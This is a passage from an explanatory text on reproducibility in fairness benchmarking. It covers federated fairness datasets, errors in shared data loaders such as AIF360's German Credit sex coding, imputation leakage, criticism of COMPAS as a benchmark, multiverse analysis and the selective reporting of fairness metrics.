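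The collections also depend on the seven interventions used to build them. A new type of method might behave similarly across scenarios where the existing methods behave differently, so a collection that is varied for today's methods may not be varied for later ones.

### Models trained across several data holders

In all of these comparisons, one team has the whole table. In federated learning, several data holders, or clients, train a shared model without exchanging their rows. Each client trains the model on its own rows and sends the updated parameters to a server, which averages them, weighting each client by its number of rows. If a client with 3,000 rows sends 0.2 for a parameter and one with 1,000 rows sends 0.6, the shared value becomes 0.3.

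*FeDa4Fair* (Heilmann, Corbucci and colleagues, 2026) provides a library and 12 ready-made datasets for testing fairness in this setting. Eight are tabular, from ACSIncome and a Dutch census, and four contain photographs. In one of the ACSIncome datasets, the clients are the 50 US states and Puerto Rico. The team dropped some rows so that every client had a clear gap, which was larger for sex in 22 clients and for race in 29. Because of these changes, the data don't measure fairness in the real states.

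The team trained a shared model in three ways: plain averaging, reweighing, and PUFFLE, which adds a fairness penalty during training. They set both fairness methods to reduce the gap between men and women. For comparison, they also trained a separate model for each client on its own data.

Plain averaging gave most clients larger gaps for both sex and race than the local models they trained alone. With either fairness method, every client's gap for sex was smaller than in its local model, but the gap for race was usually larger. Only a few clients, such as Alaska and Vermont, improved on both. The race gaps were still smaller overall than with plain averaging, so whether the fairness methods appear to help or harm on race depends on whether they are compared with plain averaging or with local models.

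Heilmann and colleagues report fairness for each client because a single score for the whole federation would hide these differences. Their library can also generate a datasheet of the settings used to create a dataset, including which rows it dropped or relabelled and with what probability. Another team needs those settings to rebuild the experiment, because the description "ACSIncome split by state" would not show that anyone had altered the data.

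## Errors and defaults that shared code passes on

Giving every method the same table makes a comparison fairer, but an error in the table affects every result. If the mistake is in a popular loading package rather than one team's private script, it affects everyone who uses the package, and their results will still agree with each other.

Suppose one loader in ten mishandles a certain column. If two teams write their loaders separately, both loaders will be right 81% of the time and both will be wrong 1% of the time. If two faulty loaders make the same mistake half the time, the teams will get matching wrong results in 0.5% of cases. The chance that a matching result is wrong is then 0.5/81.5, or about 0.6%. If both teams use the same loader, their results will match whether or not it is faulty, so the chance stays at 10%, however many other papers use that loader.

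Shared code is also easier to repair once somebody notices a mistake. Developers can correct it in one place, and version numbers show which papers it may have affected.

### Sex in AIF360's German Credit loader

Grömping showed in 2019 that the German Credit column for personal status and sex does not separate men from women. The loader in an older release of AIF360 derives sex from that column, labeling codes A91, A93 and A94 as male and A92 and A95 as female. By default it then drops the original column, so researchers who inspect only the finished table see no sign of the error.

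In August 2026, AIF360's documentation still listed sex as a default protected attribute, and the loader still ran a default preprocessing function and dropped the original column. No other column in the source file records sex, so the loader is almost certainly still using the unusable one.

A second AIF360 function, `fetch_german`, downloads the data from OpenML and also treats sex as protected. It returns 21 features, while IBM's function returns 20 from the same OpenML dataset. The extra feature may come from splitting the combined sex and marital status column in two.

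Other loaders make the same mistake. IBM's code groups the column's categories into men and women, and Responsibly splits the column into status and sex. A loading script on Hugging Face uses the same five codes as AIF360. Its description reads "German dataset for cancer prediction", so its author may have adapted it from a script for another dataset. *Modified German Credit data dataset* describes an R copy in which the column is named "Sex".

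Unlike the separately written loaders in the invented example, which were assumed to fail independently, these loaders are all based on the same wrong list of codes. A second team that writes its own loader from the original documentation can easily repeat the error.

Researchers who use AIF360's older loader can name age as the only protected attribute and add `sex` to the list of columns to drop. The developers could make this the default and keep the old behaviour as an option with a warning, so people could still rerun experiments from earlier papers.

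### A missing row and a wrong threshold

Simson and colleagues list three FairGround datasets with one row fewer than the source files:

| Dataset | Rows in FairGround's paper | Rows in the source file |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (training file) | 32,560 | 32,561 |
| Arrhythmia | 451 | 452 |
| Communities and Crime | 1,993 | 1,994 |

The copy of Adult in the R package fairmodels has all 32,561 rows of the training file, according to the package's *Adult dataset* page. Neither FairGround's paper nor its documentation explains the difference. The header mistake suggested earlier would explain it, but that is only a guess. German Credit's original file also has no header, but FairGround lists all 1,000 borrowers.

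FairGround's PyPI page for release 0.2.5 gives no row counts, so it doesn't show whether the rows are still missing. Researchers can check the release they have installed:

```python
from fairml_datasets import Dataset

for name in ["adult", "arrhythmia", "communities"]:
    print(name, len(Dataset.from_id(name).load()))
```

Omitting one of 32,561 people will hardly change a fairness score directly, but it can change which people end up in the test set for a given random seed.

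The row check in the earlier example program uses FairGround's own count for Adult, so it can't detect a row that was missing from the start. Detecting such a row requires an expected count from the source file.

IBM's code has a clearer error in a dataset of Portuguese students' mathematics grades. The documentation defines the positive outcome as a grade of at least 10, and the target column is named `g3_ge_10`, but the code sets the threshold at 12. Students with a 10 or 11 are therefore labelled as failing, although they pass under the documented definition. Everyone who uses the function gets the same target, but a team that rebuilds the experiment from the documentation gets a different one.

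Mistakes can also spread when developers copy code between projects. IBM's preprocessing for violent reoffending, which its developers adapted from another team's notebook, sorts jail stays into three bands. The first covers up to 7 days and the second more than 8 and up to 93 days. A stay of 8 days fits neither, so the code labels it as longer than three months. IBM's function later drops the column containing these labels, so the error does no harm there, but anyone who copied the code and kept the column would inherit the error.

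### Filling in missing values before the split

FairGround's quick start transforms the whole table before splitting it, so the medians that replace missing values in the training set are computed partly from the test rows. This is a form of leakage, because information from the test rows influences training.

With a random split, the size of the effect depends mainly on the number of known values. If a column is roughly normally distributed, the typical difference between the median of the training rows and the median of all rows is about

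$$1.25\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_{\text{train}}}-\frac{1}{n}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the column's standard deviation, $n$ is the number of known values and $n_{\text{train}}$ is the number of those in the training set. Take an age column with a standard deviation of 13 years and a split that puts 70% of the rows in the training set:

| Known values | Typical difference in the median |
|---|---|
| 30,000 | 3 weeks |
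| 1,000 | 4 months |
| 300 | 7 months |

This leakage changes only the filled-in values, so it is unlikely to matter in a large table with few missing values. It doesn't occur in Adult, because the missing values are in text columns, where FairGround treats "missing" as a category.

The order of filling in missing values and splitting the data matters more when the test set differs systematically from the training set. If a researcher trains on older records and tests on newer ones, a median computed from the whole table includes information from the newer records. The order also matters more for small tables with many missing values.

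Preparation steps that use the outcome can leak much more. If a researcher applies target encoding before the split, a person who is the only member of a category may end up in the test set with their own outcome as a feature. Choosing features by their association with the outcome is similarly risky. Arrhythmia has 280 columns and about 450 rows, so some columns will correlate with the test outcomes by chance. FairGround's default transformation includes neither step, but researchers may add them.

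Simply swapping the two lines in the quick start would create new problems. The `transform` function in FairML Datasets takes one table, so a researcher who split the data first would have to call it twice. It would then fill gaps in the test set with the test set's own median, and a category that appeared only in the training set would have no column in the test set. With the binarised settings, men could be the largest group in one set and women in the other, so a value of 1 would mean different things in training and testing.

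The pipeline in FairML Datasets lets researchers take the prepared table before any values are filled in, which allows a safer order:

```python
from fairml_datasets import Scenario
from sklearn.model_selection import train_test_split

scenario = Scenario(dataset="arrhythmia", sensitive_columns=["sex"])
df = scenario.load(stage="prepared")

# 1. Decide which rows go into each set
train_rows, test_rows = train_test_split(
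    df.index, test_size=0.3, random_state=1)

# 2. Calculate the medians from the training rows only
target = scenario.get_target_column()
numbers = df.select_dtypes("number").columns.drop(target, errors="ignore")
medians = df.loc[train_rows, numbers].median()

# 3. Use those medians to fill the gaps in both sets
df[numbers] = df[numbers].fillna(medians)

# 4. Transform the whole table, then separate the rows
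table, info = scenario.transform(df)
train, test = table.loc[train_rows], table.loc[test_rows]
```

Transforming the table once in step 4 gives both sets the same columns and group codes. The package still uses all the rows to choose the 200 most common categories, but the choice doesn't use the outcome and rarely matters. Researchers who want a record of which numbers were missing need to save it before step 3, because the package can't detect the gaps afterwards.

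### What can change after publication

Code that worked when a paper came out may later fail, or run without an error and give a different result.

| Change | What a second team sees | Remedy | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The download moves or disappears | An error | A cached or archived copy | The licence may not allow sharing |
| The owner revises the file | Possibly different results, with no error | A checksum to detect the change, and an archived copy to undo it | A checksum cannot recover the old file |
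| The package's defaults change | Possibly different results, with no error | A pinned version | The old version may stop running, and it keeps its faults |

IBM's COMPAS function is exposed to the first two problems. It downloads the current file from ProPublica's repository instead of a fixed version, and it doesn't verify a checksum. If AIF360's data folder already contains a file with the right name, the function uses that one. If ProPublica revised the file, researchers with old and new installations could therefore run the same code on different data.

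A dataset page on a central site doesn't always prevent this. According to OpenML's documentation, the address in a dataset's record can point to a file in another repository, and the uploader supplies the version label. Researchers still need a checksum of the file they received.

The default privileged age group in AIF360's German Credit loader has changed between releases. In the older release, the group starts at 25. By version 0.4.0, the documented group includes only people over 25, which moves 25-year-olds to the other group. Both versions cite the same 2009 paper by Kamiran and Calders for their rule. The separate `fetch_german` function starts the older group at 25, as the older release does, so researchers need to report which function they used as well as the version.

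Pinning means telling the installer to use one exact version, such as `fairml-datasets==0.2.5`. A lock file does the same for all the other packages the experiment needs. Neither keeps the data unchanged if the package downloads the files separately. Pinning also preserves errors, including those in AIF360's labels for sex, so it suits reruns of old papers better than new research.

Archived copies solve more of these problems, but researchers can't always share them. For example, sharing a copy of the US medical spending survey could let others get the data without accepting the agreement required to download it.

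Privacy can limit archiving even when the licence allows it. If a court seals someone's criminal record, a public archive may keep the old version available indefinitely. FairGround's terms forbid attempts to re-identify people but can't prevent them. Sensitive data is safer in a restricted archive, with the checksum and loading code public.

### Defaults that decide whose treatment counts

Some defaults involve value judgments as well as technical choices. For Adult, the `fetch_adult` function in AIF360 divides people into "White" and "Non-white" unless the researcher changes the setting. A paper that keeps this default can't show whether a classifier does worse for Black people than for Asian people. FairGround's binarised tables have the same problem because they divide people into the largest group and everyone else.

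The choice of a "privileged" group can also be contentious. IBM's COMPAS function gives this label to women, who reoffend less often in the data. The developers noted in a code comment that the COMPAS tool predicted worse outcomes for women after controlling for other factors. They kept the label "for now", partly because AIF360 used it too, but said it might be worth revisiting.

The choice of privileged group doesn't affect a metric that subtracts the lowest group rate from the highest, but it can reverse a metric that depends on the order in which the groups are compared. In the earlier income example, the ratio of the two groups' rates is 0.40 if men are labelled privileged. It is 2.5 if women are, which makes the classifier appear to favour the unprivileged group.

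### Why COMPAS is a poor benchmark however it is loaded

*It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) makes the more basic objection that data from criminal risk-assessment tools are a poor test of fairness methods, because the benchmarks treat the recorded outcomes as the truth. The COMPAS data record new arrests, but not everyone who commits an offence is arrested.

An invented example shows how this can distort a fairness metric. Two groups have the same reoffending rate, but the police catch more of the reoffenders in group 1. A perfect classifier flags exactly the 40 people in each group who reoffend:

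| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Reoffended | 40 | 40 |
| Of these, arrested again | 30 | 20 |
| No new arrest on record | 70 | 80 |
| Of these, flagged by the classifier | 10 | 20 |
| False-positive rate according to the records | 0.14 | 0.25 |

The classifier makes no mistakes, but its measured equalized odds difference is 0.11. Any intervention that narrowed this gap would have to turn correct predictions into wrong ones. A better loader can't fix this, because the file doesn't record who reoffended without being arrested.

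Bao and colleagues find similar problems in other columns. Past arrests depend on how the police treat different groups, and officers may record race inconsistently. Researchers can observe new arrests only among people who are not in jail, so earlier detention decisions affect who has a usable outcome.

Even a classifier that was fair on perfect data might not lead to fair decisions. Judges can ignore its predictions, and jurisdictions differ in what they recommend for each level of risk. Bao and colleagues cite a study in which the predicted probability of a new arrest for people labelled "high-risk" ranged from 10% to 42% across tools.

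They also explain why researchers keep using these datasets. Reviewers expect new methods to be tested on familiar data, and authors may have less than a week to add an experiment before a conference makes its decision. A dataset that loads in one line is especially attractive when time is short, so loading packages could reinforce the habit. Researchers who copy an earlier experiment also copy its assumptions. Bao and colleagues describe papers that treated a prediction of high risk as the preferred outcome for a defendant, only because it was labelled "positive".

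They advise researchers to avoid criminal justice data as a general-purpose benchmark and to use well-designed simulations instead. They don't oppose all research on such data, but recommend working with people who know how the justice system produced it.

FairGround only partly follows this advice. It warns about problematic datasets, but both of its main collections include criminal justice data. A researcher persuaded by Bao and colleagues would need to remove the COMPAS and police-stop scenarios before using the collections.

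### What visible defaults make possible

The main defence of shared defaults is that every experiment requires these choices anyway. Without a package, researchers often make them in scripts that nobody else can inspect. Simson and colleagues describe their annotations as a way to make the choices explicit, and they let users change most of the settings. Critics can then object to a particular line of code, as IBM's developers did in the comment about their own label for women.

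This is a good reply to the objection about groups if people inspect the defaults and act on what they find. Anyone has been able to inspect AIF360's rule for sex for years, yet it apparently remained in use seven years after Grömping's correction. Visibility also depends on accurate documentation, which the students' grades lacked.

The reply does not resolve the criticism by Bao and colleagues, because no setting can supply outcomes that nobody recorded. It does mean that a package can display the criticism whenever someone loads the data, which a file copied from an old project is unlikely to do.

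Developers could go further and provide no default for the most contentious choices. A loader could require researchers to name the protected attribute, the groups and the favourable outcome before it returns any data. Researchers would write a few more lines of code, and those lines would record their choices for anyone who later tried to rebuild the experiment.

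## Reporting results across many ways of preparing the data

When a data loader requires researchers to state their preparation choices, other teams can reproduce the result. But the result still depends on one set of choices, and another reasonable set might have reversed it, as happened with the fairness rankings on the Bank Marketing dataset. Researchers can instead run the experiment under every reasonable set of choices and report all the results, which is called a multiverse analysis.

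Psychologists introduced the method in 2016, after other teams had failed to reproduce many published findings. In one study that Simson describes, 61 analysts used the same dataset to find out whether soccer players with dark skin are more likely to get a red card. Their answers ranged from slightly lower odds (an odds ratio of 0.89) to almost three times the odds (2.93).

### How a multiverse analysis works

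1. List the choices in the experiment and, for each one, the options that an informed critic would accept.
2. Form every combination of those options.
3. Run the whole experiment once for each combination.
4. Report the full distribution of results, not just the average or the best.
5. Estimate which choices account for most of the differences.

Each new data-preparation choice multiplies the number of runs. Five choices with three options each give 3⁵ = 243 runs, and a sixth would give 729. Using ten train-test splits, with five training seeds per split, increases the 243 runs to 12,150.

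Changing one choice at a time would be much cheaper, but it can miss effects that appear only in combination. Take these invented fairness gaps:

| | Cut-off of 0.5 | Cut-off at the lowest 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary split | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Stratified split | 0.30 | 0.50 |

A researcher who starts in the top left and changes one choice at a time will see gaps of 0.30 and 0.10, but never 0.50.

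The last step is to divide the variance of the results among its sources. In this table, the average gap is 0.20 for the ordinary split and 0.40 for the stratified one, and that difference accounts for half of the variance. The average gap is 0.30 for both cut-offs, so the cut-off by itself accounts for none. The other half of the variance comes from the interaction between the two, because the effect of the cut-off depends on the split.

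### One task and 61,440 models

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, brought the method to algorithmic fairness. They used ACSPublicCoverage, a census task that predicts whether someone under 65 with an income below $30,000 has public health insurance. Race was the protected attribute, and they measured fairness with the equalized odds difference, using the largest gap between any two racial groups. They varied nine choices:

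| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Features left out | None, race, sex, or both |
| Racial groups in the training data | Keep all, drop the smallest, drop the two smallest, keep only the two largest, or drop "Some Other Race alone" |
| Numeric columns | Unchanged or scaled |
| Age | Unchanged, ten-year bins, or three or four equal-sized groups |
| Income | Unchanged, $10,000 bins, or three or four equal-sized groups |
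| Ordered categories | One-hot encoding or whole numbers |
| Model | Logistic regression, elastic net, random forest or gradient-boosted trees |
| Stratification of the split | None, by outcome, by race, or by both |
| Cut-off | A score of 0.5, or treat only the lowest-scoring 10% or 25% as uninsured |

Multiplying the options gives 4 × 5 × 2 × 4 × 4 × 2 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 61,440 models. Their fairness scores covered the whole possible range, from 0 to 1. Accuracy ranged from 0.419 to 0.722 and was only weakly correlated with the fairness score (0.19), so many models were about equally accurate but had very different fairness scores.

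Three effects accounted for 77% of the variance in fairness: stratification (37.5%), its interaction with the cut-off (31.3%), and the cut-off alone (8.1%). Each other choice or combination contributed less than 1%. Simson and colleagues repeated the whole analysis with five new seeds and got very similar figures.

The large effect of stratification surprised the researchers, but it may be partly due to chance. Each repetition seems to have used one seed, so each way of stratifying would have produced just one test set. Differences caused by which people happened to be in each of the four test sets would then be counted as an effect of stratification. Drawing several splits for each way of stratifying would separate its effect from chance.

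Such differences are more likely when groups are very small, and the smallest racial group made up only 0.01% of the data. Suppose two tiny groups each have one truly positive person in the test set, and the classifier finds 60% of positive people whatever their race. The chance that it finds one and misses the other is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, so nearly half the time it would get the worst possible score of 1 even though it treats both groups the same.

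In a second study, Simson and colleagues kept the same models and changed only how they evaluated them. They compared either all racial groups separately or the largest group with everyone else. They also varied whether the test data included the groups dropped from training, and used seven test populations, such as everyone, only US citizens, or only people in San Francisco. This gave 28 scores per model and 1,720,320 in total. For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest scores were at least 0.9 apart.

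Simson and colleagues show all 28 scores for one model with especially high variation. When they compared the largest group with everyone else, the model's score was between 0.01 and 0.17. When they kept the groups separate, it was 1.00 in 12 of 14 evaluations. Neither set of scores is a good guide to how the model treats people, because the first can hide a small group's poor results and the second may depend on a handful of people. The results come from one task, and the researchers do not claim that the same choices matter most elsewhere.

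### Choosing the result that looks fairest

If one model can score both 0.01 and 1.00, a company can publish only the 0.01. Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, compare this with p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. They distinguish two forms of fairness hacking.

Intra-metric hacking means keeping the same metric but changing which attributes are tested or reported. Meding and Hagendorff demonstrate this on a US medical spending survey with 134 yes/no attributes. At the usual 5% significance level, a perfectly fair model would appear unfair on about seven attributes by chance, and a critic could report only those. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, here 0.05/134, or about 0.0004.

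A stricter significance threshold protects only against false alarms. A company usually wants to find no discrimination, and the stricter threshold makes a real gap easier to dismiss. Reporting every gap with its confidence interval counters selective reporting, whether it is meant to show a gap or to hide one, because readers can see when the data are too few to rule out a large gap.

In inter-metric hacking, someone tries several fairness metrics and reports the most convenient one. The dispute over COMPAS shows how much the choice of metric can change the result. In ProPublica's file, the racial gap in false-positive rates is about 21 percentage points, but the gap in the share of positive predictions that were right is only about four. Both measures are legitimate, and Meding and Hagendorff do not accuse either ProPublica or Northpointe of hacking. They consider this form of hacking harder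 to prevent because the metrics measure different things and no statistical correction can determine which one matters.

Selection can also happen by accident. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, trained four types of model to reduce the gap between men and women in positive predictions on 2,754 Boston mortgage applications, using ten random splits. These are the gaps that remained:

| Model | Average over ten splits | Best split for logistic regression |
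|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.1% | 6.7% |
| Decision tree | 10.6% | 12.8% |
| Random forest | 9.5% | 10.9% |
| Support vector machine | 9.0% | 8.4% |

Logistic regression was the least fair model on average, by a wide margin, but it was the fairest on one of the ten splits. A team that ran only that split could unknowingly choose the model that is least fair on average. Testing in only one location can mislead in the same way. In a separate test, logistic regression had a gap of 8.7% in the county that includes Boston and 30.6% in a more rural area nearby.

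A small calculation shows how strong the effect of selection can be. Suppose that the true gap between two groups is 0.10 and that each measurement has a standard error of 0.07, as in the earlier example with 40 and 170 truly positive people. If a team takes several independent measurements and reports only the smallest gap, ignoring its direction, it will on average report:

| Measurements to choose from | Average reported gap |
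|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 0.037 |
| 10 | 0.021 |
| 20 | 0.011 |

With ten measurements, the team would report about a fifth of the true gap, even though it calculated every number correctly. The understatement would usually be smaller with splits of one dataset, because they share many of the same people. The average of all ten measurements would be 0.105, close to the true gap.

Developers still have reason to look for fairer models, because changing the model can make a real difference to people, which changing only the evaluation does not. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) recommends comparing the many models that perform about equally well and choosing the one with the smallest disparity. But *Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) points out that a less discriminatory model is almost always easy to find in hindsight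 on a fixed population, while it is harder to draw conclusions about people outside the data.

The two positions are compatible if developers choose a model on validation data and report its gap on separate test data. Black and colleagues also recommend that developers record every analysis they run and register their tests in advance. For lending and similar areas, they suggest that regulators test models on a population the developer has not seen.

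A multiverse analysis makes selective reporting harder because the full distribution of results includes the unfavourable ones. But a dishonest team could also use it to find the most flattering evaluation, so it protects readers only if the team publishes all the results.

### Asking other people to choose

Statistics can't settle whether to merge racial groups or which errors matter most. Simson, Draxler and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input*, therefore asked members of the public. They used the same health insurance task and explained eight choices in plain language, four about building the model and four about evaluating it. The 517 participants came mainly from a music-themed citizen science website.

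Participants could keep any combination of the nine racial groups in the data, which gives 2⁹ − 1 = 511 possibilities. Combined with the other three modelling choices, that made 16,352 models, and the researchers trained all of them.

About half of the participants chose to keep every group. The most popular evaluation also kept all groups, compared them separately and used the whole population, so it avoided shortcuts common in published papers. The most popular model was close to the best available trade-off between performance and fairness. But participants split almost evenly on the most basic question, which fairness metric to use.

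The second most popular choice of groups was to use data only from White people. Simson and colleagues suspect that the introductory text influenced this answer. A simple majority vote would have rejected it, but accepting every option with substantial support would have added models trained only on their data to the analysis. Simson and colleagues also warn that a majority can override a minority's interests, and they suggest using public input mainly to rule options out.

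The experiment is stronger evidence that people can answer such questions than that their answers are right. The participants volunteered online, many lived outside the United States, and the system was hypothetical, so none of them faced its decisions. For each question, fewer than 10% said they didn't understand it, but the researchers did not test their understanding. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) warns of "participation-washing" and argues that consultation has to suit its context. A developer who cited a quick survey as public approval would be doing what that paper criticises.

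### Costs and objections

The most obvious drawback is computing time. On one processor, 61,440 runs take about a week if each takes ten seconds, and 14 months if each takes ten minutes. To test whether fewer runs would be enough, Simson and colleagues drew random samples of 1% of their results, about 614 models, and re-estimated the importance of each choice. These estimates had an average correlation of 0.996 with those from the full analysis, but the correlation between the rankings was only 0.53. A small sample is therefore enough to identify the few choices that matter most, but not to rank the minor ones.

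Varying the evaluation choices takes even less computation, because researchers can score one set of predictions in 28 ways without retraining the model. A team with little computing power could start with these choices.

Deciding which options are defensible is harder. Some are wrong, such as comparing men and women in German Credit, and including them adds variation that doesn't reflect legitimate uncertainty. Simson and colleagues included removing minority groups as an option to show its effects, but strongly discouraged the practice. Their distribution therefore includes results from choices that researchers make but should not.

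The list also affects the shape of the distribution. Suppose one way of grouping age gives a gap of 0.15 and another gives 0.05, so half of the results are above 0.10. If the researcher adds two more groupings that also give 0.05, the share falls to a quarter, although the model has not changed. The share of runs in which a model looks fair is therefore not the probability that it is fair.

When an overall score ranges from 0 to 1 across preparations, it is often too variable to guide a decision, but a comparison between two methods can be much more stable. For example, a baseline's gap might range from 0.05 to 0.35 across 243 preparations, while a new method reduces it by 0.02 to 0.04 in 230 of them. Readers would then know that the method usually helps a little, even though no single figure describes the gap. Researchers should therefore summarise changes from the baseline, like FairGround's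 delta scores, instead of raw gaps.

A more precise question can also narrow the range of results. Simson notes that researchers who later reanalysed the red card data with a multiverse analysis argued that answers vary less once analysts agree on exactly what they are estimating. In the experiment with public input, fairness scores also varied less when the researchers held the evaluation fixed. If one choice still causes most of the variation, the team can report the results separately for each option and argue openly for one of them.

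### Using a loading package to list the choices

A loading package can support both standard defaults and multiverse analysis. The defaults give every team one result to match exactly, and the documented alternatives provide a list of other preparations to try.

A researcher could, for example, run all 288 combinations of FairGround's transformation options for one scenario and mark where the default result falls in the distribution. On Adult, many of these runs would be redundant because the numeric columns have no missing values. The three ways of handling missing numbers therefore give the same table, which leaves at most 96 different tables. Researchers should remove such duplicates before summarising the results, because the duplicates give some preparations extra weight.

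Researchers should remove data-preparation options that don't suit the experiment, such as leaving text columns unencoded for a model that needs numbers. If the model doesn't use the protected attribute, they can train it once and score its predictions twice, first using the original groups and then comparing the largest group with everyone else.

Researchers can specify and run these combinations with multiversum, a Python package for multiverse analyses. Simson developed it from the code for *One Model Many Scores* and used it in the FairGround research.

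The package's options don't cover age boundaries, income thresholds, the definition of the metric or the train-test splits, so researchers still have to add these. They can also treat different files with the same dataset name as further options. A public list of the choices that the package does cover makes selective reporting easier to spot. If a paper reports only 90 of the 96 tables, readers can ask about the other six.
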